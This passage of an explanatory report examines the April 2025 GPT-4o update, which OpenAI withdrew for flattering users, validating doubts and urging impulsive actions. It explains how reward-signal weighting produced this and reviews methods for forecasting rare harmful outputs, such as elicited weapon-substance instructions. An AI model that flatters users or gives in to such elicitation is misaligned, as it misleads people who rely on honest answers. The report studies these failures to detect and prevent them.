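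This position paper has no experiment and states its formula without a proof. Its evidence is an analogy with language models, in which Liu's earlier work reports neurons that specialize in rare words. The analogy makes specialized circuits in reward models plausible, but it doesn't show that they exist or that they cause wrong scores. The method also needs someone to identify the rare comparisons in advance. A useful first test would be to switch off the suspected neurons in a real reward model and check whether accuracy falls mainly on rare comparisons.

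### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

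OpenAI trains such models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

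OpenAI didn't publish the weights for its reward signals, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 2 points higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest answer leads by 0.7. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Changing the weights alone reverses which answer training reinforces.

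In the GPT-4o update, the weights applied to whole reward signals rather than to single comparisons. DPO's implicit weight changes how strongly a pair affects training, but never which answer the pair favors. Changing the balance between reward signals can reverse the preferred answer on every prompt where the signals disagree.

Flattering answers must have come up often in training, so the failure was not too rare to sample either. The combined reward apparently favored those answers. A method like RePULSe would not have helped if it had used the same reward, because it suppresses only answers with low scores.

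The update generally did well in automatic evaluations, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a bias with the reward signal that OpenAI had just added. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for flattery before a release and to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking one, even when the metrics look good.

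A high average score can hide other failures of this kind. For *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 test prompts that involve conflicting goals, legitimate disagreement or missing information, and collected 364 answers from four models. Only 13.7% of the answers handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. Some of the others looked cautious or precise but skipped a necessary step, such as asking whether the user had permission. Because Bao and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, these figures don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

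### Estimating rare failures from small tests

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A failure that affected one user in 10,000 would reach 50,000 people a week, but a test with 1,000 prompts would probably miss it. If 1,000 independent prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

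In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the harmful behavior, instead of recording whether one answer was harmful. A prompt that produces the behavior once in a million tries is more worrying than one that does so once in a billion, but both look safe in an ordinary test.

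Their forecast relies on a pattern among the worst prompts. If P is the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in n exceeds, then −log P tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, 1 in 100 exceeds a probability of 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴, so that −log₁₀ P falls from 6 to 4, or two thirds of its value. Two more tenfold increases in n bring it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues estimate the trend by fitting a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, after taking logarithms twice.

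They tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the values, were too low 72% of the time.

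The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test that sampled answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

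Small risks can also add up across many prompts, even when no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The forecasts assume that the prompts in use resemble those in the test, and nobody has checked the forecasts at the scale of billions of requests. For a rare category, the assumption is the bigger problem. If 0.1% of requests are medicine questions with a hint of self-harm, a test of 1,000 prompts contains about one, and the ten highest values probably come from other topics. A developer would need to write many such questions and forecast that category separately.

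Measuring a tiny failure probability by ordinary sampling can take thousands of answers per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) needs fewer because it uses the same kind of importance weights as RePULSe, here for measurement. It makes an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, samples answers from that version, and weights each one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe version. If a failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000, 500 ordinary samples have a 5% chance of including one. If the unsafe version fails 10% of the time, 500 samples contain about 50 failures, each of which counts for about a thousandth of an ordinary one. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of this size. However, the estimate will be too low if the original model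 can fail in a way that the unsafe version almost never does.
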